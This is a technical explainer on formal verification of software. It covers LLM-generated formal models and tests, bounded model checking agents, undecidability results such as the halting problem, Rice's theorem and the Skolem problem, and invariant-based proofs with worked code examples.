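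Shashank also gave ten short programming requests to three Claude models, which wrote both the code and its tests. Each request contained a planted contradiction. One asked for a checkout function that made shipping free from $50 but never lowered the charge when items were added to the cart. These requirements conflict because a $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 cart costs $50.00. All 30 programs passed their own tests, but together they violated 33 requirements. FCP mistakenly certified three of the 33. All three concerned a gift card with a maximum balance of $500, and the formalisations and the programs all misread the same phrase about that limit.

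No program can satisfy a contradictory request, so the 33 violations don't measure how often language models get ordinary requests wrong. The study does show that tests written by the code's author can hide a contradiction. FCP found nine of the ten contradictions before any code was written. But 25 of the language models' 30 summaries mentioned the contradiction, so a programmer who read the summaries would have learned of most of the contradictions without formal methods.

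### Models extracted from existing code

Before a model checker can explore existing code, someone has to write a model that keeps only the relevant parts of the code's state. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of language models that write formal or semi-formal models, such as software diagrams. It found that language models generally handle the syntax well but struggle with the meaning.

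*Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents Model-Bench, a set of 400 short Python programs. For each program, a language model must write a model in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for describing state machines, which the model checker TLC can explore. DeepSeek-V3, the best language model tested, produced a TLA+ model that passed TLC for 66.25% of the programs, given three samples per program. On average, its TLA+ models contained only 49.55% of the states in reference models that people had corrected by hand. Many errors came from differences between the languages. For example, Python numbers the elements of a list from 0 and TLA+ numbers them from 1, so a literal translation of `dp[0]` refers to an element that does not exist.

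Rewriting the programs beforehand made the TLA+ models more faithful. A script turned each program into a single loop with a counter for the current position and one branch for each block of instructions, which is already close to a TLA+ model. The share of matching states rose to 68.54%, but the share of programs with a passing model fell to 56%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewritten code made it harder to pass by restructuring the program into something easier. They tested only openly available language models from 2024 and 2025, so the change after rewriting is more informative than the scores themselves.

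*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sets the same task for real concurrent and distributed systems. Its eleven examples range from an operating system lock to the 5,360 lines of code that ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, uses to elect a leader. The benchmark checks whether a model compiles, runs in TLC, conforms to recorded runs of the real system, and satisfies a list of expected properties.

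The team reran the benchmark with newer language models in May 2026 and reported the results in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* Nearly all the generated TLA+ models compiled, and they averaged about 46% for conformance and 41% for the expected properties. Scores were high for simple locks and much lower for distributed systems.

Etcd is a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, which use a published protocol called Raft to agree on the order of changes. When the researchers asked Claude to model Etcd's implementation, it produced a model that compiled, ran in TLC and looked polished. But the model was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd's code. Checking it would have verified a protocol that experts had already studied for years, and would have missed any mistakes Etcd's programmers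 made in implementing that protocol.

Claude Sonnet wrote a model of ZooKeeper's leader election that recorded votes incorrectly. In ZooKeeper, each server keeps a map from the other servers to their latest votes, so a new vote from a server overwrites its old one. The model instead added each new vote to a set. After a server changed its vote, the set contained both votes, and any later step that counted votes could go wrong.

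The other error concerned messages from a later election round than the receiving server's own. The real server advances its round number and then processes the message. The model allowed a server to process a message only if the message's round was no later than its own, so a server that had fallen behind could never catch up. According to the SIGOPS article, the real code passes through such a state in every election. TLC would never have explored the steps that follow it.

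### What connects a model to its code

As with the simplified order controller in the previous section, extra runs in a model can cause false alarms, but a proof of a safety property still holds for the code. If the model lacks some of the code's runs, the proof may not hold for the code, because a missing run may contain a bug. Model-Bench's similarity score detects only missing states, so a model with all the reference's states and a million others would get a perfect score.

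Mechanical translation connects the model strongly to the code, because a fixed program derives the model by applying the same rules to every line. The translator must be correct and support everything the code uses. FCP translates Python functions into formulas for an SMT solver and rejects code with floating-point numbers or regular expressions. Before relying on a translation, it compares the formulas with the real function on every call in a large test set, which had 1.36 million calls for the checkout function. Of 1,535 requirements that had held on all the test calls, the solver then proved 1,517 for all inputs in the declared ranges and found counterexamples to seven. The other 11 were proved only up to a fixed number of calls. In one counterexample, a deliberately faulty function for masking card numbers accepted a number that began with a no-break space.

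A refinement proof can connect the code to a model that a person or a language model wrote freely. One defines when a state of the code corresponds to a state of the model, and then proves two things:

- Every starting state of the code corresponds to a starting state of the model.
- Whenever the code takes a step, the model can take a matching step, or stay where it is, so that the two states still correspond.

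By induction, every run of the code then has a counterpart in the model. If the correspondence also preserves the facts that a safety property mentions, any such property proved for the model also holds for the code. In the ZooKeeper example, suppose two states correspond if the model's set contains exactly the votes in the server's map. Both are empty at the start. If a server that has voted for A changes its vote to B, the map goes from {A} to {B}, but the set goes from {A} to {A, B}. The states no longer correspond, so the proof fails at this step and exposes the mistake, even if no test has included a changed vote.

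A refinement proof covers every run, but someone must find the correspondence between the code and the formal model and prove that it holds at each step, which can take far more work than writing the model. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a study in which a language model writes C code, a formal model and a mapping between their parts at the same time. Such a mapping is a natural starting point for a refinement proof, but without the proof, a person still has to check that the mapping is correct.

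Comparing traces takes the least work but is the weakest method. SysMoBench records real runs and cuts them into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. TLC then checks whether the model allows each step. A mismatch identifies the faulty action, as with the changed vote. But a match covers only what the system did during the recording. In one benchmark run, the traces never used a certain way of acquiring a lock, so they gave no evidence about that part of the model. The comparison also can't detect extra behaviour in the model, since a model that allows every step matches every trace.

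*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) guards against overly permissive models by combining traces with model checking. Its language-model agents write a TLA+ model, compare it with recorded runs, and use TLC to check that it cannot reach invalid states. If TLC finds a violation, the agents must work out whether the code, the model or the property is wrong, and they report a bug only after reproducing it in the real code. Specula gets the maximum score on SysMoBench's current tasks. It found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems. The team has reported 89 of them so far, and developers have confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

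A bug reproduced in the code is real regardless of how well the model matches the code. When TLC finds nothing, there is no bug to reproduce, and the code may still have a buggy run that the model lacks. Specula's record is therefore good evidence that it finds bugs, but much weaker evidence that a system without reported bugs is correct.

### Running a bounded checker on the code itself

In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid extracted models. Their system, BMC-Agent, uses existing bounded model checkers, mainly CBMC, which translates C code mechanically into a formula. CBMC needs a property to check and can't handle a whole operating system in one query, so language-model agents write a contract for each function. The precondition is what the function requires of its inputs, and the postcondition is what it guarantees when those requirements are met. CBMC can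 then check one function at a time, using contracts in place of many of the functions that function calls.

The following function, slightly simplified from one in an operating system that a programmer wrote with substantial help from language models, combines four bytes into a number:

```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
    return p[0] | p[1] << 8 | p[2] << 16
         | (uint32_t)p[3] << 24;
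}
```

An agent might first propose the precondition that `p` is not null. CBMC finds a counterexample in which `p` points to fewer than four readable bytes, so `p[3]` lies outside the buffer. BMC-Agent then examines the callers and finds that they always provide four bytes. The agent changes the precondition to require four readable bytes, and CBMC proves the function safe. When CBMC checks a caller, it must show that the caller satisfies this precondition.

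Such changes are risky because a strong enough precondition removes any counterexample; with the precondition "false", every function passes verification. BMC-Agent uses the solver to check whether any known caller could violate the new condition, and rejects the change if one could. In a test on 600 functions, it ran 611 rounds of refinement and rejected 95 changes.

A counterexample may also come from an unrealistic environment. BMC-Agent replaces the contracts of called functions with their real code, checks whether the callers can supply the failing inputs, and tries to reproduce the failure in a compiled program. A language model then judges whether the situation could arise on the real system. The 600 functions all come from VibeOS, the same operating system as `read_u32`. This process reduced their 3,670 counterexamples to 43 reports, and Sun and colleagues confirmed 21 of those by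 reading the source. The whole run cost an estimated $90, or 15 cents per function.

About half of the reports were false alarms, even though a solver had produced a counterexample for each. The solver is reliable about the query it receives, but language models help write that query. FM-Agent, which relies on a language model's reasoning instead of a solver, made 120 reports on the same code, of which 20 were real bugs. Six of those were violations of intended behavior, such as a sound driver that reports success after failing halfway. BMC-Agent found no bugs of that kind. Its confirmed bugs were mostly arithmetic overflows and accesses outside a buffer.

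Sun and colleagues also applied BMC-Agent to widely used software. They proposed 42 fixes for Linux, and the maintainers had merged 14 by 23 November 2026. Many of the fixes concern rarely tested error handling, such as drivers that switch off a device's clock even though the device failed to suspend. In eleven other projects, Sun and colleagues confirmed 68 defects by reading the source, including 32 in the bootloader u-boot and seven in a C compiler written mainly by Claude. People wrote most of the other projects, so these counts show that the method finds bugs in real systems code, but not whether language models write more bugs than people do.

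When CBMC finds no counterexample, BMC-Agent records the function as "verified clean", as it did for some functions in the OpenSSL cryptographic library. This result means that no input allowed by the precondition violates the selected checks within the chosen limit on loop iterations, provided the functions replaced by contracts obey those contracts.

A bounded proof like this one can miss a bug that appears only in runs longer than the bound. In three deliberately faulty programs from Shashank's gift-card study, four requirements held for every sequence of up to ten calls but failed on longer ones, at calls 21, 41 and 4,155.

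Many overflows can occur in a short execution. Suppose a function reads a packet with a variable number of entries and computes their total size as `count * 4` in 32 bits. A count of 2³⁰ gives a size of 0, so an eight-byte packet that contains only the header passes the length check, and reading the first entry goes past the end of the buffer. CBMC can find this error with a limit of one loop iteration.

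The precondition can matter even more than the limit. Other programs can call `read_u32`, but BMC-Agent has examined only the callers inside VibeOS. If an outside program passes a three-byte buffer, the function reads past the end, even though CBMC has proved it safe under its contract. Whether the bug is in `read_u32` or in the outside program depends on the function's intended contract, which nobody wrote down.

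## Why infinite-state programs have no general method

The bounded checks in the previous section stop after a fixed number of loop iterations. Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out a tool that works without such a limit and can decide whether any given program with unbounded state is correct. People still prove many individual programs of this kind correct.

### Where the extra states come from

The order controller had 40 states. The web shop around it can outgrow any fixed number in several ways:

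- It counts orders with an integer, and a mathematical integer has no largest value.
- It stores each cart on the heap, as a list that grows with every item.
- It prints categories and subcategories with a recursive function, and every unfinished call takes up room on the stack.
- It puts orders in a message queue while the warehouse is busy.
- It starts a process for each visitor, however many there are.
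- It measures time, and a clock with real values passes through infinitely many of them in a second.

Some kinds of unbounded storage make verification harder than others. A finite machine with one stack cannot compute everything a computer can, but a finite machine with one unbounded queue that never loses messages can. It can take messages from the front and put them back at the end, so it can read through the queue repeatedly and use it as memory.

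### Halting and Rice's theorem

Suppose somebody had written a function `halts(p, x)` that always correctly reports whether program p stops on input x. Then one could also write this:

```python
def trouble(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

When `trouble` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it stops, and it stops if `halts` predicts that it loops. Either way, `halts` gives a wrong answer, so no such function exists.

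Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to properties that depend only on what a program returns for each input, counting "never returns" as a possible outcome. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide which programs have it.

The proof turns a decision method for the property into one for halting. Consider the program that loops forever on every input, and suppose it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead, since deciding one decides the other.) Some program g has the property. To find out whether p stops on x, write a new program without running it:

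```python
def h(y):
    p(x)
    return g(y)
```

If p stops on x, then h returns whatever g returns, so h has the property. If p doesn't stop, h never returns anything and lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property for h would also decide whether p stops on x. For example, let g always return −1. Then h returns a negative number exactly when p stops on x, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever returns a negative number.

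Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the program text, such as whether it contains a loop, or questions like "does it stop within a million steps on input 0?", which a computer can answer by running the program. If a function returns a negative number for some input, a computer will eventually find this out by working through all the inputs, giving each more and more steps. But there is no general way to confirm that a function never returns a negative number.

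### Two counters are enough

Halting is undecidable even for very simple programs. A counter machine has a finite list of instructions and a few counters that hold whole numbers from 0 upwards. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, and branch on whether a counter is 0. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a machine with two counters can simulate any computer.

A long tape of digits, with a read head somewhere in the middle, can represent a computer's memory. If the digits to the left of the head are 3, 1, 4 and those to the right are 1, 5, 9, the numbers 314 and 951 can store them, each with the digit nearest the head last. Moving the head one place to the right removes the final 1 from 951, leaving 95, and appends it to 314, giving 3141. Appending a digit means multiplying by 10 and adding the digit, and removing one means dividing by 10 and dropping the remainder. A machine that can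 only add and subtract 1 can multiply and divide by using a third counter. To multiply by 10, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from the counter holding the number and adds 1 ten times to the third counter, until the first reaches 0.

That makes three counters, a, b and c. To reduce them to two, store all three in the single number m = 2ᵃ·3ᵇ·5ᶜ. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, m is 12. Adding 1 to b means multiplying m by 3, which gives 36, and subtracting 1 means dividing by 3. Counter b is 0 exactly when 3 doesn't divide m. The second counter, s, starts at 0 and serves as scratch space:

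```python
# add 1 to b
while m != 0:
    m = m - 1
    s = s + 3
while s != 0:
    s = s - 1
    m = m + 1
```

The simulation is very slow, but speed does not affect decidability. So no algorithm decides halting for programs with two unbounded integers, even if they only add 1, subtract 1 and test for 0. Each of these steps can be expressed in linear integer arithmetic, which is decidable, so the undecidability comes from repeating the steps an unknown number of times.

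### A class of programs is not a program

It is easy to read these theorems as statements about each program in a class. Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for all of them. It doesn't mean that a given program can't be proved correct. This one uses an unbounded integer and a loop:

```python
def countdown(n):
    while n > 0:
        n = n - 1
    return n
```

For every whole number n ≥ 0, a loop that subtracts 1 from n on each pass until it reaches 0 will stop and return 0, because n can't skip 0. The halting problem doesn't prevent us from proving this.

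However, every sound proof system lacks a proof of non-termination for some program that never halts. Otherwise, one could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs, until either the program stopped or a proof turned up. Kurt Gödel's work supplies an example that hardly anybody needs to verify, a program that searches the consequences of the axioms of set theory for a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops, but the axioms can't prove this. Stronger axioms can, but they can't prove the same about a program that searches their own consequences.

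The practical problem is programs that have a proof nobody has found. A few lines of code can search for positive integers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n > 2. The search never succeeds, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. There is also no computable formula that uses a program's length to limit the length of its shortest proof. With such a formula, a computer could decide which programs have proofs by trying every proof up to the limit, but a self-referential program much like `trouble` shows that this decision is impossible in general. If a language model fails to prove a program correct in a thousand attempts, that is some evidence that the proof is hard to find, but there is no general rule for when to give up.

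### Real computers are finite

Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle none of this applies to it. A deterministic program on a finite machine either stops or returns to an earlier state and then loops forever, so one could run it and wait to see which happens.

Finite memory alone does not make checking a program practical. One gibibyte of memory is 8,589,934,592 bits and has 2^8,589,934,592 possible states, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. Symbolic model checkers have handled 10¹⁰⁰ states, a number with 101 digits. Deciding whether a program limited to n bits of memory can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete, and the known general algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

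A program's structure helps verification much more than its finiteness does. For the repaired order controller, IC3 found the lemma that every order being packed is paid. This lemma still holds if the retry counter is unbounded, because it doesn't mention the counter. A short argument often covers memories of every size, and then treating the memory as unbounded has no downside, provided someone also checks for overflow.

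### Four kinds of arithmetic loop

Loops that do only a little arithmetic fall between straight-line code and counter machines, and small changes to them determine what an algorithm can find out about them. One natural goal is to find a loop's strongest polynomial invariant, a finite list of polynomial equations that hold on every pass through the loop and imply all other such equations. Hilbert's basis theorem guarantees that the list exists, but not that an algorithm can find it.

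In an affine program, every assignment has the form x := 3x + 2y − 7, with variables multiplied only by constants, and the program chooses freely between its branches. Michael Karr found an algorithm for the linear equations in 1976. Hrushovski, Ouaknine and colleagues (2018), in *Polynomial Invariants for Affine Programs*, gave one for all polynomial equations. One of their examples is this loop:

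```python
x, y = 3, 2
while 2*y - x >= -2:
    x, y = 10*x - 8*y, 6*x - 4*y
```

Their method ignores the loop condition and finds an equation equivalent to (3x − 4y)² = x − y. Both sides are 1 at the start. Each pass doubles 3x − 4y and multiplies x − y by 4, so the two sides stay equal. If t = 3x − 4y, then x − y = t², which gives x = 4t² − t and y = 3t² − t. So 2y − x = 2t² − t, which is never below −1/8. The loop condition therefore always holds, and the loop never ends.

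States that never occur can still satisfy the equations. For example, x = 33, y = 24 satisfies the invariant with t = 3, but t is always a power of 2 in this loop. Hrushovski and colleagues point out that whether an affine program with several branches can reach a particular state is undecidable, although all the polynomial equations its reachable states satisfy are computable.

Adding tests for equality undoes even Karr's result. Hrushovski and colleagues credit Markus Müller-Olm and Helmut Seidl with the proof that it is then undecidable whether a given linear equation holds at a given line. Counter machines show why. In the fragment below, `*` stands for a free choice, and `assume` lets a run continue only if the condition is true:

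```python
z = 0
while *:
    z = z + 1
assume x == z + 1
```

If x is a non-negative integer, some run gets past the last line exactly when x is at least 1. The program can also test x = 0 directly, so it can imitate both branches of a counter machine's zero test. The equation 0 = 1 holds at the program's final line exactly when no run reaches that line, which means the machine never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether a linear equation holds at a given line would therefore solve the halting problem.

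Suppose instead that the program has no tests and only one path, but may multiply variables together:

```python
x, y, p = 1, 2, 1
while *:
    x, y, p = y, 2*y - 3*x, p*x
```

The variable x runs through the sequence 1, 2, 1, −4, −11, −10, 13, …, in which each term is a fixed combination of the two before it. The Skolem problem is to decide whether such a sequence, with any number of earlier terms in the combination, ever contains 0. It has been open for almost a century. *Strong Invariants Are Hard* (Müllner, Moosbrugger and Kovács, 2023) proves that computing the strongest polynomial invariant of such loops is at least as hard.

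A simplified version of the argument uses p, the product of all earlier terms. Once the sequence reaches 0, p becomes 0 and stays there, so only finitely many states have p ≠ 0, and the strongest invariant allows only finitely many such states. Standard algebra can check whether the number it allows is finite. If it is infinite, the sequence has no zero. If it is finite, running the loop must eventually make p equal 0 or repeat a state, which settles whether the sequence has a zero. An algorithm for finding the strongest invariant would therefore solve the Skolem problem. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm can't exist.

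With multiplication and several branches, the matter is settled. Müllner and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Hrushovski's group that no algorithm computes the strongest polynomial invariant for this class. Here is a member of it:

```python
x, y = 4, 2
while *:
    if *:
        x, y = x*x, y*y
    else:
        x, y = x + 2*y + 1, y + 1
```

The invariant is x = y². Squaring both variables preserves it, and so does the other branch, because y² + 2y + 1 = (y + 1)². This is the strongest polynomial invariant, and it took two lines to find, although no algorithm can find the strongest one for every program in the class. Müller-Olm and Seidl's algorithm would also find it, since it computes all polynomial invariants up to any chosen degree. But no algorithm can determine, for every program in the class, the degree beyond which there are no new invariants to find.

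### Where the Skolem problem stands

According to *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026), the Skolem problem is equivalent to deciding whether a linear while loop over the integers, with a linear condition, terminates. Some cases are easy to decide. For example, the sequence that starts 26, 128, 134 and continues with uₙ₊₃ = 11uₙ₊₂ − 49uₙ₊₁ + 75uₙ never reaches 0, because every term leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. A loop that stops only when it reaches a zero term of this sequence therefore runs forever.

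That example comes from Bacik, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences*. They also give a sequence that nobody can settle. The following loop computes its terms and stops at the first zero:

```python
a, b, c, d, n = 1, 0, 1, 0, 0
while 4*a + 8*c + n != 0:
    a, b = -4*a - 7*b, 7*a - 4*b
    c, d = 8*c - d, c + 8*d
    n = n + 1
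```

The tested value starts 12, 49, 374, 6003 and changes sign infinitely often. Nobody knows whether it is ever 0. Bacik and colleagues proved that the loop doesn't stop within the first 10¹⁰⁰⁰ passes. If the nth value is 0, it is divisible by every power of 17, which restricts the base-17 digits of n. Only sixteen infinite strings of digits are possible, and each has a nonzero digit so far to the left that n would have to exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

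The remainder trick fails here because, for every m, the sequence has terms divisible by m. Bacik and colleagues also report that no closed set defined by polynomial equations and inequalities is a suitable invariant, so any invariant proving that the loop runs forever, if it does, must come from outside this large and commonly used family. But replacing `8*c` with `4*c` makes the question decidable, because the dominant part of the formula then factors into a product of two cosines, and results from number theory limit how close each cosine can come to 0.

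In general, the Skolem problem is decidable when each term depends on at most four earlier ones, and open from five onwards. Terence Tao has called this "faintly outrageous". AI systems settled many old problems in 2026, including the Unique Games Conjecture in complexity theory (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026), but the Skolem problem was still open in November, according to *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (Hagihara, 2026).

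Some algorithms would work if certain conjectures hold. In *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026) let H be the largest absolute value among the order, the coefficients and the starting values. After a routine step that splits a sequence into simpler ones, they expect any zero to occur before position exp(exp(10·H·log H)), provided H is large enough. They show that this follows from a strengthened form of Cramér's conjecture on the gaps between primes. An algorithm could then check every term up to that position, but for H = 12 the position has more than 10¹²⁹ digits. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, 2026) notes that the algorithm may give wrong answers if the conjecture is false.

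A different approach, for sequences whose formula has no repeated roots, searches in parallel for a zero and for a number m that divides no term. It relies on conjectures only to guarantee that the search ends. Either result is a proof, so a false conjecture could keep the search from ending but could not make it certify a faulty program. A verifier should therefore prefer this kind of dependence on conjectures.

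### Infinite classes that an algorithm can handle

Some classes of infinite-state programs are decidable because they lack one particular ability.

A pushdown system is a finite machine with one stack, and it models recursive functions whose variables each have finitely many possible values. The stack can grow without limit, but the effect of a call depends only on the state in which it begins. Eight true-or-false variables give 256 states, so there are at most 65,536 pairs of starting and ending states. An algorithm first collects the pairs produced by calls that make no further calls. It then uses these pairs as shortcuts for inner calls, repeating until no new pairs appear. The algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of states, but exponential in the number of variables. Two recursive threads that share variables have two stacks, which can store the two halves of a Turing machine's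 tape, so no algorithm can always decide whether such a program can reach a given state.

Petri nets can have any number of counters and can add to them or subtract from them, but they can't branch on whether a counter is 0. They suit systems with many identical processes, where each counter records how many processes are in a given phase. Without the zero test, reachability is decidable, as Ernst Mayr proved in 1981. Results completed in 2021 show that the problem is complete for Ackermann time, and the Ackermann function grows so fast that its value at (4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. Many safety properties only require solving an easier problem. For example, to prove that two processes never print at once, it is enough to show that the "printing" counter can never reach 2 or more, whatever the other counters hold. This problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the worst case still needs exponential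 memory, but practical tools solve many instances.

Timed automata are finite machines with clocks that all run at the same speed. The machine can reset a clock and compare it with whole numbers. Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed that the infinitely many clock values fall into finitely many groups. If a machine compares its only clock with nothing larger than 2, it can't distinguish 1.3 from 1.7, and six groups are enough: exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, between 1 and 2, exactly 2, and above 2. With several clocks, the order of their fractional parts also matters, because it determines which clock reaches a whole number next. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of clocks, and deciding whether the machine can reach a given state is PSPACE-complete. The problem becomes undecidable if the machine can also pause clocks.

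A programmer who wants an automatic check may do better to remove a zero test or a clock that can pause than to shrink the program. A large recursive program may be easy to check if its data is finite, but no general method can check even small programs with two counters that can be tested for zero.

### Any number of processes

A protocol for n servers has finitely many states for each n, but its designers want it to work for every n. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that whether it does is undecidable in general. For any program p, one can design a system in which n processes simulate n steps of p, each storing one cell of p's memory, and raise an alarm if p has halted by then. Each system is finite, so a model checker can determine whether it raises the alarm. But the alarm stays silent for every n exactly when p never halts. Checking the first thousand sizes may therefore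 reveal nothing about the next one.

Some families of programs can be much easier to verify. If the processes are identical and have no names, counting how many are in each phase may give a Petri net. For rings of processes that pass around a single token carrying no data, Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi showed in 1995 that several common types of property hold for every ring size if they hold for rings of up to five processes. A model checker can then prove the property for all sizes by checking a few small rings. Without the token-ring theorem, a check of five servers is only a bounded proof.

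### Designing programs so that they have proofs

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has worked with physicist Max Tegmark on proposals for provably safe AI, often hears the halting problem raised as an objection to them. He replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable.

This is a correct answer to the halting problem. Turing's and Rice's theorems concern methods that must handle every program, including `trouble` and programs nobody would want to write. An engineer can instead choose a decidable class of programs, or require each program to come with a proof and reject those without one. The Linux kernel's verifier works in a similar way, which is why it sometimes rejects safe programs.

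The reply doesn't help with the huge amount of code that people wrote without verification in mind, and Omohundro himself expects a difficult period in which older systems remain vulnerable. Restrictions also exclude some useful programs. For instance, if every program in a language halts, nobody can write that language's interpreter in the language itself. If `interp(p, x)` were such an interpreter, then q(x) = interp(x, x) + 1 would also be a program in the language, and running q on its own text would give q(q) = q(q) + 1, which is impossible. A web browser has to run whatever code a page contains, so its designers can't guarantee that the code will stop, but they can try to prove that the code can't read another page's data.

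Designing a program for verification also requires knowing why it should work. The author of a sorting routine usually knows this, and the proof makes that reason explicit. Training a neural network produces its weights but no reason why they give the right behaviour. Omohundro therefore focuses on software, hardware and cryptography that could withstand attacks by AI systems, and his reply to the halting objection offers no way to prove that a trained network will itself behave safely.

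## Proving programs with unbounded inputs by invariants and induction

No algorithm can verify every program with unbounded state, but many of these programs have short proofs. The proof for the `countdown` loop in the previous section took one sentence. Such proofs use induction, which saves time on a large finite machine and is necessary for a program with infinitely many states.

### Division by repeated subtraction

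This function divides a by b, for whole numbers a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1, by counting how often b can be subtracted:

```python
def divide(a, b):
    q, r = 0, a
    while r >= b:
        q, r = q + 1, r - b
    return q, r
```

When the function divides a = 17 by b = 5 by repeated subtraction, the pair (q, r) starts at (0, 17) and goes through (1, 12) and (2, 7) to (3, 2), so the quotient is 3 and the remainder is 2. The specification requires that a = qb + r and 0 ≤ r < b when the function returns. The number of loop passes depends on the inputs and has no upper limit, so a bounded check can't cover every case.

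The proof uses the condition that a = qb + r and r ≥ 0. It has to meet three obligations:

1. The condition holds before the first pass. At that point q = 0 and r = a, so it becomes a = 0·b + a and a ≥ 0.
2. Every pass preserves it. Suppose it holds and the loop runs again, which means r ≥ b. The new values are q + 1 and r − b. Multiplying out gives (q + 1)b + (r − b) = qb + r = a, and r − b ≥ 0 because r ≥ b.
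3. It gives the specification when the loop ends. The loop ends only when r < b, and the condition supplies the rest.

The condition is an inductive invariant if it meets the first two obligations. None of the three obligations involves the number of passes through the loop. Each concerns code without loops, so an SMT solver can check it like any other straight-line code.

The argument so far proves only partial correctness. Proving that the function returns also requires a termination measure, a whole number that never falls below zero and gets smaller on every pass. Here r is one, because each pass reduces it by b, which is at least 1.

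The case b = 0 shows why the measure is necessary. All three obligations still hold, and the third does so because r never drops below zero, so the loop never ends. Only the measure fails, because subtracting 0 leaves r unchanged.

Proving that some loops terminate requires a measure made of two numbers, compared in dictionary order, with the second number used only to break ties. Suppose that at each step a warehouse robot either removes one loose item or opens a box, which adds an unknown number of loose items. The number of loose items can rise, and the number of steps can't be known in advance. But the pair (unopened boxes, loose items) decreases at every step, and such pairs can't decrease forever, so the loop terminates.

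### Why a true property may need strengthening

To show that q can't overflow when `divide` runs on 32-bit integers, it is enough to prove that q ≤ a, since a fits into 32 bits. This property is true, but it fails the second obligation. If a = 5, b = 1, q = 5 and r = 9, then q ≤ a holds, but the loop runs again because r ≥ b and raises q to 6, which is above a.

The function never reaches that state, because 5·1 + 9 is 14, not 5. But the second obligation also covers unreachable states, which is why the order controller's property was not inductive on its own either. We can fix this by adding a = qb + r and r ≥ 0 to the invariant. Then, after any pass, qb = a − r ≤ a, so q ≤ a because b is at least 1.

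A stronger invariant can be easier to prove than a weaker one, because the proof must show that it holds at the end of each pass but may also assume it at the beginning. An invariant can also be too strong to prove. For example, q = 0 holds at the start, but the first pass makes it false.

When a solver rejects an invariant at the second step, it can return the state that caused the failure, which is often a good hint about what to add to the invariant. Anyone who looks at a = 5, b = 1, q = 5 and r = 9 will probably notice that bq + r is 14, when it should equal a. IC3 uses such states to strengthen invariants automatically when the machine is finite. With unbounded integers, there are infinitely many facts one could add, and no method always finds the right one.

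### Induction over lists

Proofs about recursive functions on lists need induction over the data instead of over the passes of a loop. Every finite list is either empty or consists of a first element and a shorter list. So a property holds for all lists if it holds for the empty list and if, for any x and xs, it holds for [x] + xs whenever it holds for xs. This method, called structural induction, also works for trees and other recursive data.

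The following code is a simple compressor that replaces each run of equal letters with the letter and a count, so "aaab" becomes ("a", 3), ("b", 1).

```python
def encode(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    return add(xs[0], encode(xs[1:]))

def add(x, runs):
    if runs and runs[0][0] == x:
        return [(x, runs[0][1] + 1)] + runs[1:]
    return [(x, 1)] + runs

def decode(runs):
    if not runs:
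        return []
    x, n = runs[0]
    return [x] * n + decode(runs[1:])
```

The property to prove is that `decode(encode(xs)) = xs` for every list `xs`. For the empty list, both functions return the empty list. Assume the property for `xs` and consider `[x] + xs`. The encoder returns `add(x, encode(xs))`, and the proof cannot continue from here because the assumption contains nothing about `add`.

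The lemma decode(add(x, runs)) = [x] + decode(runs) lets the proof continue. If the first run consists of x's, `add` increases its count from n to n + 1, and the decoder produces one more x at the front. Otherwise, `add` puts a new run of length 1 at the front, with the same effect. By the lemma, decode(add(x, encode(xs))) equals [x] + decode(encode(xs)), which equals [x] + xs by the assumption.

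Like a loop invariant, the lemma appears in neither the code nor the specification, so somebody has to think of it.

The proof also assumes that counts can grow without limit. If the file format stored each count in one byte, a run of 256 letters would get the count 0 and vanish on decoding. The programmer would then have to split long runs or restrict the theorem to shorter inputs.

### Refining an abstraction

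Computers can find some invariants on their own. In the order controller, a true-or-false flag replaced the retry counter, but a person had to choose the flag. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues described in 2000, chooses such flags automatically. It can be tried on this loop, where `*` again stands for a free choice:

```python
while True:
    lock()
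    old = new
    if *:
        unlock()
        new = new + 1
    if new == old:
        break
unlock()
```

The program holds a lock while it looks for a job. When it finds one, it releases the lock and counts the job. It should never lock twice in a row or release a lock it doesn't hold. The variable `new` can be any integer, so the program has infinitely many states.

The method begins with a coarse model that records only the current line and whether the lock is held. A model checker explores it and reports a violation in which the program locks, finds no job, goes round the loop and locks again. A solver then finds that the real program can't take this path, because the path sets `old` to `new` and then requires them to differ. The violation therefore exists only in the model, and the contradiction shows that the model needs to track whether `new` equals `old`, so the method adds a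 second flag for this.

When the program reaches its last test in the refined model, either it holds the lock and the two variables are equal, or the lock is free and they differ. In the first case it leaves the loop and releases the lock, and in the second it repeats the loop and takes the lock again. Both actions are allowed, so the property holds for every value of `new`. The two cases form an inductive invariant, which the method built from flags. If the solver had found that the real program could follow the reported path, the path would have been a genuine bug.

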